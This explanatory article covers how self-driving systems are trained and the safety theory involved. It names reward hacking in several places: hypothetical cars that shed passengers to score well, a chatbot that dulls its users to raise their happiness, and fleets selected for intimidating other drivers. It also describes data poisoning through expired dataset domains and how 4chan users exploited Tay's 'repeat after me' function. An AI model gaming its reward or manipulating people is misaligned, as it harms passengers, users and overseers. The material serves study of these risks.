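# Training data and safety in self-driving cars: learning from road data, from internet data and in bounded environments

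## How driving systems learn and where their data come from

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision, within stated conditions. Its operational design domain is the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. In 2009, before the modern era of deep learning, Google began the project that became Waymo, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo now says it has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Tesla's customers use a driver-assistance system that they must supervise, and the company opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.

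Neural networks do much of the driving in self-driving cars. These are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples, so different examples lead to different driving. The examples may come from customers' cars, employees paid to drive, simulators, or video and text that people post on the web. "Road data" and "internet data" each cover several arrangements with quite different risks, which makes a simple safety comparison between them misleading.

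### Modules and single networks

The older design is modular. A perception module finds and classifies objects, a prediction module estimates where each will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Suppose a car in a country that drives on the right is at a green light with no arrow, waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. This is called an unprotected left turn, and Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of data on its supervised system in Europe, lists such turns among the things that make a drive complex. The perception module detects a van 60 metres away, the prediction module estimates that it will be in the junction in four seconds, and the planning module keeps the car waiting.

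An engineer can read each of those outputs and see which one was wrong. But Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors accumulate as each module passes its output to the next. If perception misjudges the van's speed, the planner works from the wrong speed and cannot check it against the image.

An end-to-end driving model is one trained network that maps sensor input to a planned path or to vehicle controls. Early examples, ALVINN and later NVIDIA's DAVE-2, mapped input directly to control commands, and Xu and colleagues note that these models performed poorly in rare situations and unfamiliar places. Later designs such as UniAD keep perception, prediction and planning as visible stages but train them together, so that training can use planning errors to correct the perception stage that caused them.

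The two designs have become more alike. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. Waymo still rejects a pure end-to-end design because it is hard to see how such a system reaches a decision. A separate layer checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's networks pass learned numerical summaries to one another, but they also output explicit objects and road layout that this layer can check. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo is arguing against its competitors' designs, and none of this is a measured comparison.

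### Learning one left turn

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the actions that human drivers took in recorded situations. For the left turn, the developer gathers thousands of recordings that pair the sensor data at each moment with what the driver did, such as hold, creep forward or go. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the driver's action. The developer doesn't have to specify how large a gap in traffic is large enough, because the model learns this from the examples, but the examples also include the habits of drivers who cut in too early. Xu and colleagues list two further weaknesses. Dangerous events are rare in the recordings, and a model that drifts slightly off the human's path (half a metre too far into the junction, say) may reach a position that no recording covers, where its next error is likely to be bigger.

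Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding or penalising the results. The model attempts the turn repeatedly in a simulator, receiving a reward for getting across and a penalty for hitting the van or making it brake hard. It sometimes ends up half a metre too far out, so it gets practice at recovering. The developer has to choose the rewards, which isn't necessary with imitation, and has to supply a simulated van that reacts.

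Driving models can be tested in an open or a closed loop. In an open-loop test, the developer compares the model's predictions with a recording, so a van in the recording drives on as it originally did, whatever the model would have done. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next, so the van brakes if the self-driving car pulls out in front of it. Waymo likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, and treats the closed loop as a requirement for reinforcement learning.

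Imitation and reinforcement are methods of training. Vision-language-action models and world models are kinds of network, and developers use them with both methods.

A vision-language-action model is a network first trained on images and text, then adapted to output driving actions. Developers hope that this earlier training will help in situations that fleet recordings rarely contain, such as a police officer waving left-turning cars through a red light. The web has many pictures and descriptions of officers directing traffic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more limited approach, in which a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini sends hints to the rest of the driving system. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can prompt the car to turn round even when the lanes beside the fire are clear. Waymo does not let the model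 steer because it considers such models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space.

A world model is a learned model that predicts or generates how a scene will develop. Given the first second of the left turn and the instruction that the car pulls out now, it produces the following seconds, including the van. Developers use world models to create training scenes, to test a driving system, or within the system to compare possible moves. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that generates matching camera and lidar images (lidar measures distance with laser light). In one demonstration, the simulation starts from a real event and continues with generated footage in which the car avoids a vehicle going the wrong way.

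### Customer cars

Ordinary owners produce most of Tesla's road data during their everyday driving. CleanTechnica (2021), reporting a presentation by Tesla's Autopilot team, described clips of 45 seconds to a minute that contain video, motion-sensor readings, GPS position and odometry (the record of distance travelled). A developer can use these clips to reconstruct the path the human driver chose, which is what imitation learning needs.

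Tesla chooses which data to collect from owners' cars, and one of its methods is "shadow mode". NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, explained in 2021 that a network runs in the car and makes predictions without controlling the car, and the system logs its mistakes. For example, the network might predict that the car on the right will cut in, and software checks a few seconds later whether it did. Engineers turn the failures into a training set of difficult cases, retrain the network, and send the new version back to the cars.

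Tesla's engineers also write triggers, rules that determine which scenes the fleet saves. Tesla had 221 triggers in 2021, according to the machine learning newsletter Dynamically Typed. *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, published by the electronics distributor Arrow, gives the example of a bicycle carried on the back of a car, which the network in use at the time misinterpreted. Tesla had the fleet send more scenes with a bicycle on or near a car, and paid labellers marked which bicycles were being ridden and which were being carried. In general, labels came from people, radar readings and large networks too slow to run in a car.

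NVIDIA described a training set of about a million ten-second clips, which took up 1.5 petabytes and held roughly 2,800 hours of driving. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, reported that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, put its fleet's output at the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or over four million hours. The two figures come from different years and can be compared only roughly, but at such volumes almost everything depends on which data are selected for training.

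Xu and colleagues sum up the common approaches to picking in a formula for the value of a scene *s*:

V(s) = w_r · R(s) + w_u · U(s | θ) + w_d · D(s | D_train)

R is how dangerous the scene is by physical measures, U is how uncertain the current model θ is about it, D is how far it lies from the scenes already in the training data, and the three weights w set how much each counts. The thousandth left turn at an empty junction scores near zero on all three. A turn in fog with a tram coming scores high until the model has learned it, then U falls and the scene loses value. Xu and colleagues offer this formula as a summary of other people's methods, and it doesn't include how well the human in the clip drove. Elluswamy has argued that robots trained on human data learn values in line with human ones. He may be right, but they learn from bad drivers as well as good ones, and Xu and colleagues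 warn that demonstrations are often noisy and sometimes poor.

### Paid drivers and driverless cars

Companies also employ drivers to collect data. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes marked cars that Tesla owns and operates to gather road data with sensors and cameras. The records include the driver's actions as well as images, only staff can add to them, and the company knows who drove and can choose the route. This method is expensive because a paid driver meets dangerous events no more often than anyone else does, and the company pays for all the uneventful hours in between.

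Waymo long relied on this kind of manual driving. It says its cars have now driven far more miles on their own than with human drivers, and that it also trains on data from the autonomous miles, which earlier versions of the system produced. Simply imitating those versions would copy their faults, so Waymo uses a program it calls the Critic to flag poor driving in the logs. Other software generates a better alternative for each flagged event, and the new version trains on these alternatives. The Critic then checks the fix in simulation, and a safety review determines whether the new version is released.

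An outsider cannot tell how independent that check is. Waymo warns that without a strong Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but it also says that the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. If that model has a blind spot for some kind of hazard, all three may share it. Waymo's separate trajectory checks and human reviewers only partly address this concern.

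### Simulators

In a simulator, the developer's own software produces the data. The software issues the actions, so the record of them is exact, and outsiders cannot add scenes directly. Xu and colleagues value simulation for its controlled supply of rare and risky situations, but they see a weakness in the effort needed to keep simulated road users behaving like real ones. The safety researcher Philip Koopman put the objection more bluntly in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied by pointing to its crash record, while Waabi, another developer, defended the realism of its simulator. A crash record reflects the performance of the finished car, so it cannot show how much the simulated training contributed. Answering Koopman's question requires comparing simulated scenes with real ones.

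### Internet video and text

Internet data are fixed collections of video, images or text taken from the web, where anyone can upload material. Some of this material is dashcam footage, but most has nothing to do with driving. Text at best describes a driver's actions in words. A video of a left turn shows the junction but rarely the steering angle or the pedals, so a developer who wants a system to imitate the driver must first estimate what the driver did.

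Nobody controls who adds to the web. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that troll farms publish false material that reaches millions of people every month, and that language models may absorb it during training. Many large datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, so their contents can change after release. An entry in PromptRiskDB, an online atlas of attacks on AI, describes researchers who found that some of the listed domains had expired and were for sale. Anyone who buys one can choose what later users of the dataset download from that address. Automatic filters check datasets of this size, and people review samples. Deliberately corrupting training data is called data poisoning, and the standard cautionary example involves a chatbot.

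### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and lines from professional comedians, and intended it to pick up more language from its conversations. Within hours it was posting messages that denied the Holocaust and abused feminists. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets.

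Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first described the trouble as a by-product of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", as quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (Spokane Public Radio, 2016). In an apology on its blog on 25 March, Microsoft described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, which it did not name, and admitted a critical oversight.

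Most retellings assume that Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, learned from the abuse it received. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a scholarly review of attacks on machine learning, cites Tay as proof that poisoning happens outside the laboratory. An early catalogue of such attacks by MITRE, an American research organisation, lists Tay under poisoned training data, and the copy on Hack Liberty gives Microsoft's blog post as its only source. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that Tay absorbed the abuse and began to produce it on its own.

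Tay had a function that made it repeat any message beginning "repeat after me". The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies made this way. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the day from posts on the message board 4chan for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users there started provoking Tay at 11:00 but had little success. At about 16:50 one of them discovered the repeat function by chance, and five minutes later another had posted instructions. Thomas first wrote that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced later, but he withdrew the claim the same day after looking for examples and finding none. He and the security blog flyingpenguin concluded that the function was a hand-written rule left in from older chatbot software, and that testers should have caught it.

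Some offensive tweets had no such prompt. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had internalised what trolls taught it. Thomas reads it as the ordinary output of a program that strings together phrases from a large body of text. The reply fits his explanation equally well, because Tay's original training data also came from the public. Telling the two apart would require Tay's answers to the same question before and after the abuse, or a record of what changed inside it. Microsoft has published neither, and Thomas had no access to the code.

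It is well established that users coordinated, that they made Tay repeat abuse on request, and that Microsoft meant Tay to learn from conversation. It is plausible but unproven that Tay learned its abuse from users during those 16 hours. Bots of this kind can go wrong that way. Thomas quotes an anonymous developer whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch, and who used the logs to trace the change to one hostile person. That account describes the mechanism better than anything in the public record on Tay.

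### Four questions inside one comparison

Tay is a poor stand-in for "training on the internet", because several things were true of it at once that need not go together. It helps to ask four questions of any learning system:

- What are the data about?
- May the people who produce them be hostile?
- Does the system keep learning after release?
- Do its actions affect the data it later learns from?

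| System | Subject of the data | Hostile producers? | Learns after release? | Actions affect later data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Online chat, its own task | Yes, and some were | Microsoft intended it to; how far it did is unproven | Yes: its replies drew more provocation |
| Language model trained on one web crawl | Almost everything | Yes, for some pages | No | No, the crawl is already complete |
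| Driver trained on logs of human driving | Roads | Rarely | No; changes arrive as new versions | Not on the road, though shadow-mode errors influence which clips engineers keep |
| Fleet retrained on its own logs | Roads | Rarely | Yes, in batches, after tests | Yes |

Relevant training data still harmed the chatbot Tay, since every message it received was an example of what it was supposed to produce. By contrast, a photograph of a police officer on a news site is off topic for a driving model but almost certainly harmless.

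A language model trained on a web crawl is fully like Tay in one respect: some of the people producing its data may be hostile. But the attacks work differently. Someone who plants a web page has to guess how it will affect a future model, while the 4chan users saw Tay's replies at once, adjusted, and told each other what worked. Attackers get this feedback from open internet interaction, where a system learns from live exchanges with unvetted people or systems, but not from a fixed collection. A car whose vision network was first trained on web images is therefore exposed to whatever the collection contained on the day it was downloaded, and Tay's case provides very little evidence of how serious that exposure is.

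A fleet retrained on its own logs is usually classed as learning from road data, but as with Tay, its behaviour affects what it later learns. In the left-turn example, a car that pushes into small gaps will record oncoming drivers braking for it, so its logs will show many small gaps that ended without a crash. A car that waits for very long gaps will record hardly any turns through moderate ones. If either car is retrained on its own logs without correction, its habit may become stronger, even with no hostile person involved. Waymo flags poor driving and generates alternatives to address this problem, and the tests before each release allow time to catch a bad lesson. Tay, if it learned at all, had no such delay between receiving a phrase and being able to tweet it.

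A single car can belong to several rows. In Waymo's car, one component began with Gemini's general training and other parts learned from manual driving, and Waymo repeatedly retrains on driverless logs. The four questions therefore need to be answered separately for each part.

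## Theory: learning from recorded driving and learning by acting in the world

Theorists have studied what happens when a system's actions affect the data it learns from, and their results favor different approaches. One group has proved that learning from a fixed collection of recordings is safe under the group's own definitions, and argues that learning by acting in the real world is not. Imitation learning researchers have shown that a model trained only on recordings can drive badly, and that letting it act corrects this.

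### The cars that drove off empty

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue for learning from fixed data. Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and Shalev-Shwartz has been its chief technology officer, so both have a stake in the industry. The paper's proofs are short enough for a reader to check.

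They divide machine learning into learning from data and learning from experience. In learning from data, a model h receives an input x (a camera image, say) and should produce the right output y (what the human driver did). The pairs come from a fixed distribution D, and training looks for the model with the smallest average loss ℓ:

minimise over h: E_{(x,y) ~ D} [ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) ]

Learning from experience is reinforcement learning. A policy π chooses an action a in each state s of the world, and training looks for the policy with the largest average reward R over whole sequences of states and actions:

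maximise over π: E_{(s,a) ~ P_π} [ R(s, a) ]

E stands for the average over the distribution in the subscript, and the two formulas differ most in their subscripts. D stays the same for every model tried in training, but P_π depends on the policy, because the van in the left-turn example reacts to the car. Reinforcement learning therefore raises its reward by changing what happens.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry about a product that combines the two methods. A company trains a driver on data until it is safe enough to sell, puts millions of cars on the road, and lets reinforcement learning improve the driving there. The reward is a weighted sum:

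R = c_s · R_s + c_u · R_u + c_c · R_c

R_s is −1 if an accident occurs and 0 otherwise. R_u penalises driving below the legal speed. R_c penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as rough driving. The designers forgot to reward carrying people, so the cars could one day stop, let their passengers out, lock the doors and drive along the highway empty at the legal speed. They would score well because they would have no accidents, hardly any jerk and no need to slow down for pick-ups.

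A designer could add a term for passengers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a strong enough optimiser will find another gap, however many obvious terms the designer adds. (Their formula already has one, since it penalises driving below the limit but not above it.)

In their other example, a company trains a chatbot on a large amount of web text, releases it to hundreds of millions of users, and lets it go on learning with the reward "make people happy". The chatbot might learn that people are happier when they are less intelligent and use its conversations to make them so, and a generation could pass before anyone noticed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the training on web text safe. The danger begins when the chatbot learns from its users, as Microsoft intended Tay to do. Their distinction is therefore between learning from fixed data, whether from roads or the internet,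 and learning by acting on the real world.

### Defining a safe learner

The proofs require a definition of a bad outcome. An *alignment verifier* is a function R_a that takes a sequence of states and returns 1 if the sequence accords with human interests and 0 otherwise. A distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if R_a returns 1 with probability at least 1 − δ on a sequence drawn from it.

One could then call a reward safe if every policy that comes close to maximising it produces a δ-aligned world, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this definition as too broad. If self-driving cars worked exactly as designed, but professional drivers lost their jobs and social unrest followed, the definition would count this as a failure of alignment, although any labour-saving machine could have the same effect. They therefore distinguish "strategic" harm, in which the learner changes the world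 during training to raise its reward, from "agnostic" harm, which emerges later as a side effect.

The distinction depends on the *buffered environment*, a substitute world, such as a simulator, in which the learner trains. It has the same observations and actions as the real world but different states, and a mapping μ links each real state to a substitute one. Every policy π has two distributions over sequences, P_π in the real world and P̂_π in the buffered environment. A learner is *δ-non-strategic* if it trains in a buffered environment and P̂_π is δ-aligned for its final policy π.

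That definition doesn't include P_π, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause harm on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and classify all such harm as a butterfly effect or malicious use. Neither label fits the harm caused when a car misjudges a gap and hits a van.

### Theorem 1: learning from data is non-strategic

The proof treats the dataset as a buffered environment. The environment picks a recorded example (x, y) at random, the model outputs its answer h(x), and the environment picks the next example independently of that answer. The verifier checks only the states (the examples), not the actions (the model's answers). It therefore receives the same sequences whichever model the training selects, and if the recordings were acceptable before training, they remain acceptable.

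The proof is valid, but it establishes much less than the word "safe" suggests. Two models could be trained on the same left-turn clips, one that waits for the van and one that outputs "full throttle" for every image. The van in the recording drives on unharmed whichever model is used, so the verifier passes both. The theorem would hold even for a training method that picked its model at random.

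This follows from letting the verifier see states but not actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this involves no loss of generality. That is reasonable in the real world or a good simulator, where a bad action soon leads to a bad state, as when full throttle causes a crash two seconds later. But in a dataset, the next example doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the verifier has no access to the consequences. If the state included the model's answer, the verifier could tell the two models apart, and the proof would fail.

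The theorem shows that a model training on finished recordings cannot improve its score by changing them. Its actions in training don't affect passengers, so it cannot discover that empty cars earn more reward. But it may still misjudge gaps, copy a reckless driver or fail in fog, and these more ordinary failures can also kill people. The theorem also assumes that the recordings are acceptable, which someone has to check separately, whether they come from a road or from the web.

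### Theorem 2: three million clips

When reinforcement learning runs in a simulator, the policy's actions do change the simulated states, so the first proof doesn't apply. Theorem 2 offers a test instead. It assumes that a human who watches a sequence from the simulator can tell whether it is acceptable. The developer chooses a tolerable failure rate δ and a tolerable chance ν of being fooled, and draws at least

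m = ln(1/ν) / δ

sequences at random. If the human accepts all of them, the developer can conclude with confidence 1 − ν that the policy's failure rate in the simulator is at most δ.

Suppose a policy's true failure rate is δ′. A random sequence is then acceptable with probability 1 − δ′, and m random sequences are all acceptable with probability (1 − δ′)^m. Since 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), that probability is at most e^(−δ′m). This is less than ν for any δ′ above δ, so a policy that is too dangerous will rarely pass.

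If a developer accepts one bad sequence in a million and a 5% chance of passing a policy that is worse than that, the test needs about 3 million sequences, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3. At 30 seconds each, they would take 25,000 hours to view, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. The test would also reject many good policies, because a single bad sequence is enough to fail. A policy with half the permitted failure rate would produce 1.5 bad sequences on average in 3 million, and would fail nearly four times out of five. Similar arithmetic, with miles in place of sequences, determines how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety.

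The guarantee covers only driving in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians never step out between parked cars, 3 million clips will not show how the policy handles one who does. The guarantee also depends on the reviewers. If they overlook half of the bad sequences at random, it weakens from one in a million to two in a million, which the developer can offset by doubling the number of clips. Adding clips does not help if the reviewers overlook every case of a particular type of failure.

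Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore expect human validation to suit some tasks better than others. Anyone watching the cars get rid of their passengers would see that something was wrong. But a reviewer of the chatbot's conversations would not notice users' intelligence declining, because the simulator's state has no explicit variable for intelligence and each conversation may look pleasant. The researchers compare this decline to the theory that lead in pipes and pots gradually dulled Rome's ruling class. They say validation can probably work in narrowly defined applications, but they don't claim to have shown that it works for driving. Driving has slow harms too. If a fleet gradually taught oncoming drivers to brake for it, it might never produce a clip that a reviewer would reject.

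They offer no test for reinforcement learning on real roads, because producing the clips could itself be dangerous. They conclude that such training is categorically unsafe.

### How small errors add up

Theorem 1 does not establish how well a model trained on recordings will drive. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classic answer. Standard learning theory assumes that a model faces the same kinds of situations in use as in training. That assumption fails for a model that imitates recorded driving, because its own steering affects what the camera shows next.

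Suppose a drive consists of T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In situations that the human driver got into, the model departs from the human's action with probability ε_t at step t, and ε is the average of these probabilities. The model makes its first error at step t with probability at most ε_t. Until then it has driven exactly like the human, so it has added no cost. In the worst case it never gets back to a familiar position after the error and pays the full cost at every remaining step, which comes to at most T. Adding up over all steps gives

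added cost ≤ T · (ε_1 + … + ε_T) = T · Tε = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the added cost is 10. At five decisions per second, this is a 20-second drive, and a model that agrees with the human 99.9% of the time may go wrong for up to a tenth of it. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound. If errors had no effect on later steps, the added cost over the original 100 steps would be at most Tε, or 0.1.

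Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks reach this bound. In the example, this happens if all the errors fall on the first step, so the model has a 10% chance of driving 100 bad steps, an average of 10. If the errors are spread evenly and the car still never recovers, the average is about 5 bad steps. Real cars recover from most small errors, so the bound is a worst case and a poor forecast of everyday driving.

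### Letting the learner make mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record human driving and train a model on it.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the human say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new model on all of it, and return to step 2.

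To see why this helps, compare a drive in which the model makes all T decisions with one in which the human takes over for the last decision, then for the last two, and so on until the human makes them all. Each drive differs from its neighbour in one decision. The model and the human disagree on that decision with a probability that averages ε over the drive, and a disagreement costs at most u, the price of one wrong action when the human drives from then on. Over T such changes the added cost is at most

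u · T · ε

If u is 1, the example gives 0.1 instead of 10. A human can usually correct a half-metre drift within a few steps, so u stays small. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, no human can recover, so u may be as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one. The comparison also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because its ε refers to situations that the model gets into, which may be stranger and harder to learn than those the human gets into. The number of training rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT.

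Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart could fall off at any point. A model trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and contained little recovery from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a similar test on Super Mario Bros., a model trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

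The results from both games suggest that adding more good driving to the training data does not always make a model safer. A careful driver rarely makes the half-metre errors from which the model needs to learn to recover, so recording more hours adds few examples of them. But carrying out step 2 of DAgger on a real road means letting a partly trained model drive among other people. A simulator avoids this problem. It is also a buffered environment in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' sense, so their argument and the theory of imitation both favour training in a simulator.

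In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) tested that arrangement at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot. They trained one policy on recordings alone, another in a simulator that shifts real images to new viewpoints, and a third in a world model. In both the simulator and the world model, a separate model replaced the human in DAgger. It was given the human driver's position a few seconds later in the recording and computed a path to that position from wherever the policy had strayed.

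| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Average error against recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings alone | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Simulator with shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that matched the recordings best was by far the worst at driving, so a developer who relied on open-loop tests would have released it. The driving tests covered only steering and took place in another simulator, MetaDrive. Goff and colleagues also gave the two simulator-trained policies to 500 openpilot users for about two months. The users engaged the system for roughly half the distance they drove, which suggests that they found it usable but does not show whether it was safe.

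City driving gave a similar result. In *Urban Driver*, Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021) trained planners on 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto and scored them on collisions and departures from the road in simulation. Plain imitation scored 3,091, where lower is better. Adding random disturbances to the training examples lowered the score to 567, and training in a closed-loop simulator built from the recordings lowered it to 260.

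### How bad must recordings be?

Researchers have since disputed how far the T² bound applies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a model trained only on recordings can fall behind the expert in proportion to the length of the drive, rather than its square. This requires training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The result also requires that the same network is used at every step, that it can represent the expert's behaviour, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections brings no general advantage.

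Human traffic data don't fit the last condition well, since two drivers facing the same gap often decide differently. Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when experts' decisions vary.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about actions such as steering. A model can match an expert's chess move exactly, but its steering angle can always be off by a fraction of a degree, so guarantees that rely on exact matches do not apply to steering. They construct control tasks in which a simple imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances in the system die away by themselves. The recordings in these tasks are consistent with two different systems, so the learner cannot determine which one it is in. Copying the expert well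 enough to match the recordings will destabilise one of them.

They also found ways to avoid this problem. Some involve more complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes part of the benefit of committing to several actions to predicting actions from earlier states, since policies that do this but choose a new action at every step perform comparably. Plain imitation also works if the expert's drives are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert reliably brings the system back under control. This gives developers a reason to value variety in their recordings over volume.

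### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can also predict a human's actions accurately for the wrong reason. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a thought experiment about training two identical networks to drive. One receives the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered.

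Suppose the camera takes five images a second and the driver brakes for four seconds because of a pedestrian. The light is off in the first of the 20 images and on in the other 19. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will be right in those 19 images without detecting the pedestrian. When this network drives by itself, it approaches the pedestrian with the light off, so it doesn't brake, and because it doesn't brake, the light stays off. The network with the covered dashboard has to find the pedestrian in the image, and it drives well.

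De Haan and colleagues use the term causal misidentification for this failure, in which the model treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the example with the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Every clip may be genuine, accurately labelled and recorded by an excellent driver, so checking the data's source or labels would not expose the problem.

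The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but a car's own recent movements can have the same effect. A driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, so a model can predict the driver's actions well by repeating the most recent one. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model with access to its past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the models drove, the one with past positions covered about half the distance of the other and needed 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30. It also had more collisions, but the number varied so much between runs that the difference is weak evidence by itself.

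Scheel and colleagues saw the same pattern in the planner they trained with random disturbances. Its failure score rose from 567 to 843 when they added the car's history. But their best planner, which they trained in closed loop, also had access to that history. This suggests that history is harmful mainly when training doesn't expose the model to the results of its own actions.

In de Haan and colleagues' game experiments, models with a misleading cue either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. To solve this, they train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that contains the real causes. They do this either by asking an expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network drive with different subsets and comparing the results. As with DAgger, the missing information comes from an intervention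 rather than from more recordings.

### Retraining on traffic that the fleet has changed

Once a fleet is on the road, its developer gets data on situations that the model itself brought about, which DAgger requires. If a supervising human takes over, the recording also includes a correction. In driverless cars nobody takes over, so the better action has to come from another source, such as Waymo's Critic and its associated software, which are meant to supply it. The fleet also changes how other people drive, and these changes enter the next dataset.

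Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the mathematics for this kind of feedback. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. Retraining then means choosing

θ_next = the θ that minimises E_{z ~ D(θ_now)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Theorem 1 assumes that D is fixed. Each round of retraining uses a finished dataset, so the theorem applies to any single round. It doesn't apply to the series of rounds, because the model now on the road affects the data used to train the next model. Over many rounds, retraining a fleet on its own logs is a slow form of learning by acting in the world.

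As a simplified example, suppose a model predicts what share of oncoming drivers will slow down to let the car turn left. Without the fleet, 20% would. The higher the prediction, the more readily the fleet's cars pull out, and the more drivers have to slow down. Suppose the true share is therefore 20% plus half the predicted share. With a prediction of 20%, the true share becomes 30%. After retraining, the model predicts 30%, and the true share rises to 35%. With further retraining, it rises to 37.5% and eventually settles at 40%.

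At 40% the prediction is correct, and further retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. Comparing its predictions with new recordings would show no error, even though twice as many drivers now slow down as before the fleet arrived, some perhaps sharply. If the drivers' reaction were twice as strong, the prediction would rise with each retraining until all oncoming drivers were braking. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably curved, and that it may not otherwise.

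Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, which is doubtful in a city where people are still getting used to robotaxis. Stability also offers little reassurance. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously, however the data respond to the model. A stable model may not even have the lowest possible prediction error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the odds of a coin toss shift towards the prediction. The model with the lowest error shifts them further than the stable model does, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

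In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test of whether training would lead a model to exploit such an effect. The model predicts two random numbers, and predicting one of them badly makes the other easier to predict in future. Ordinary training did not produce this behaviour. But when they trained several models side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the selection favoured models that had made their own future task easier, even though the measure of success was unchanged.

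A developer who tries several versions on the road and keeps the one with the best figures is selecting in a similar way. A version that intimidates other drivers into giving way might complete its turns faster and so be kept. Krueger and colleagues did not study driving, so this is an inference from their toy problems and simulated news recommender. To prevent the effect, they rotated models between separate environments so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the toy problems but not in the recommender. The equivalent for a fleet would be to move versions between cities.

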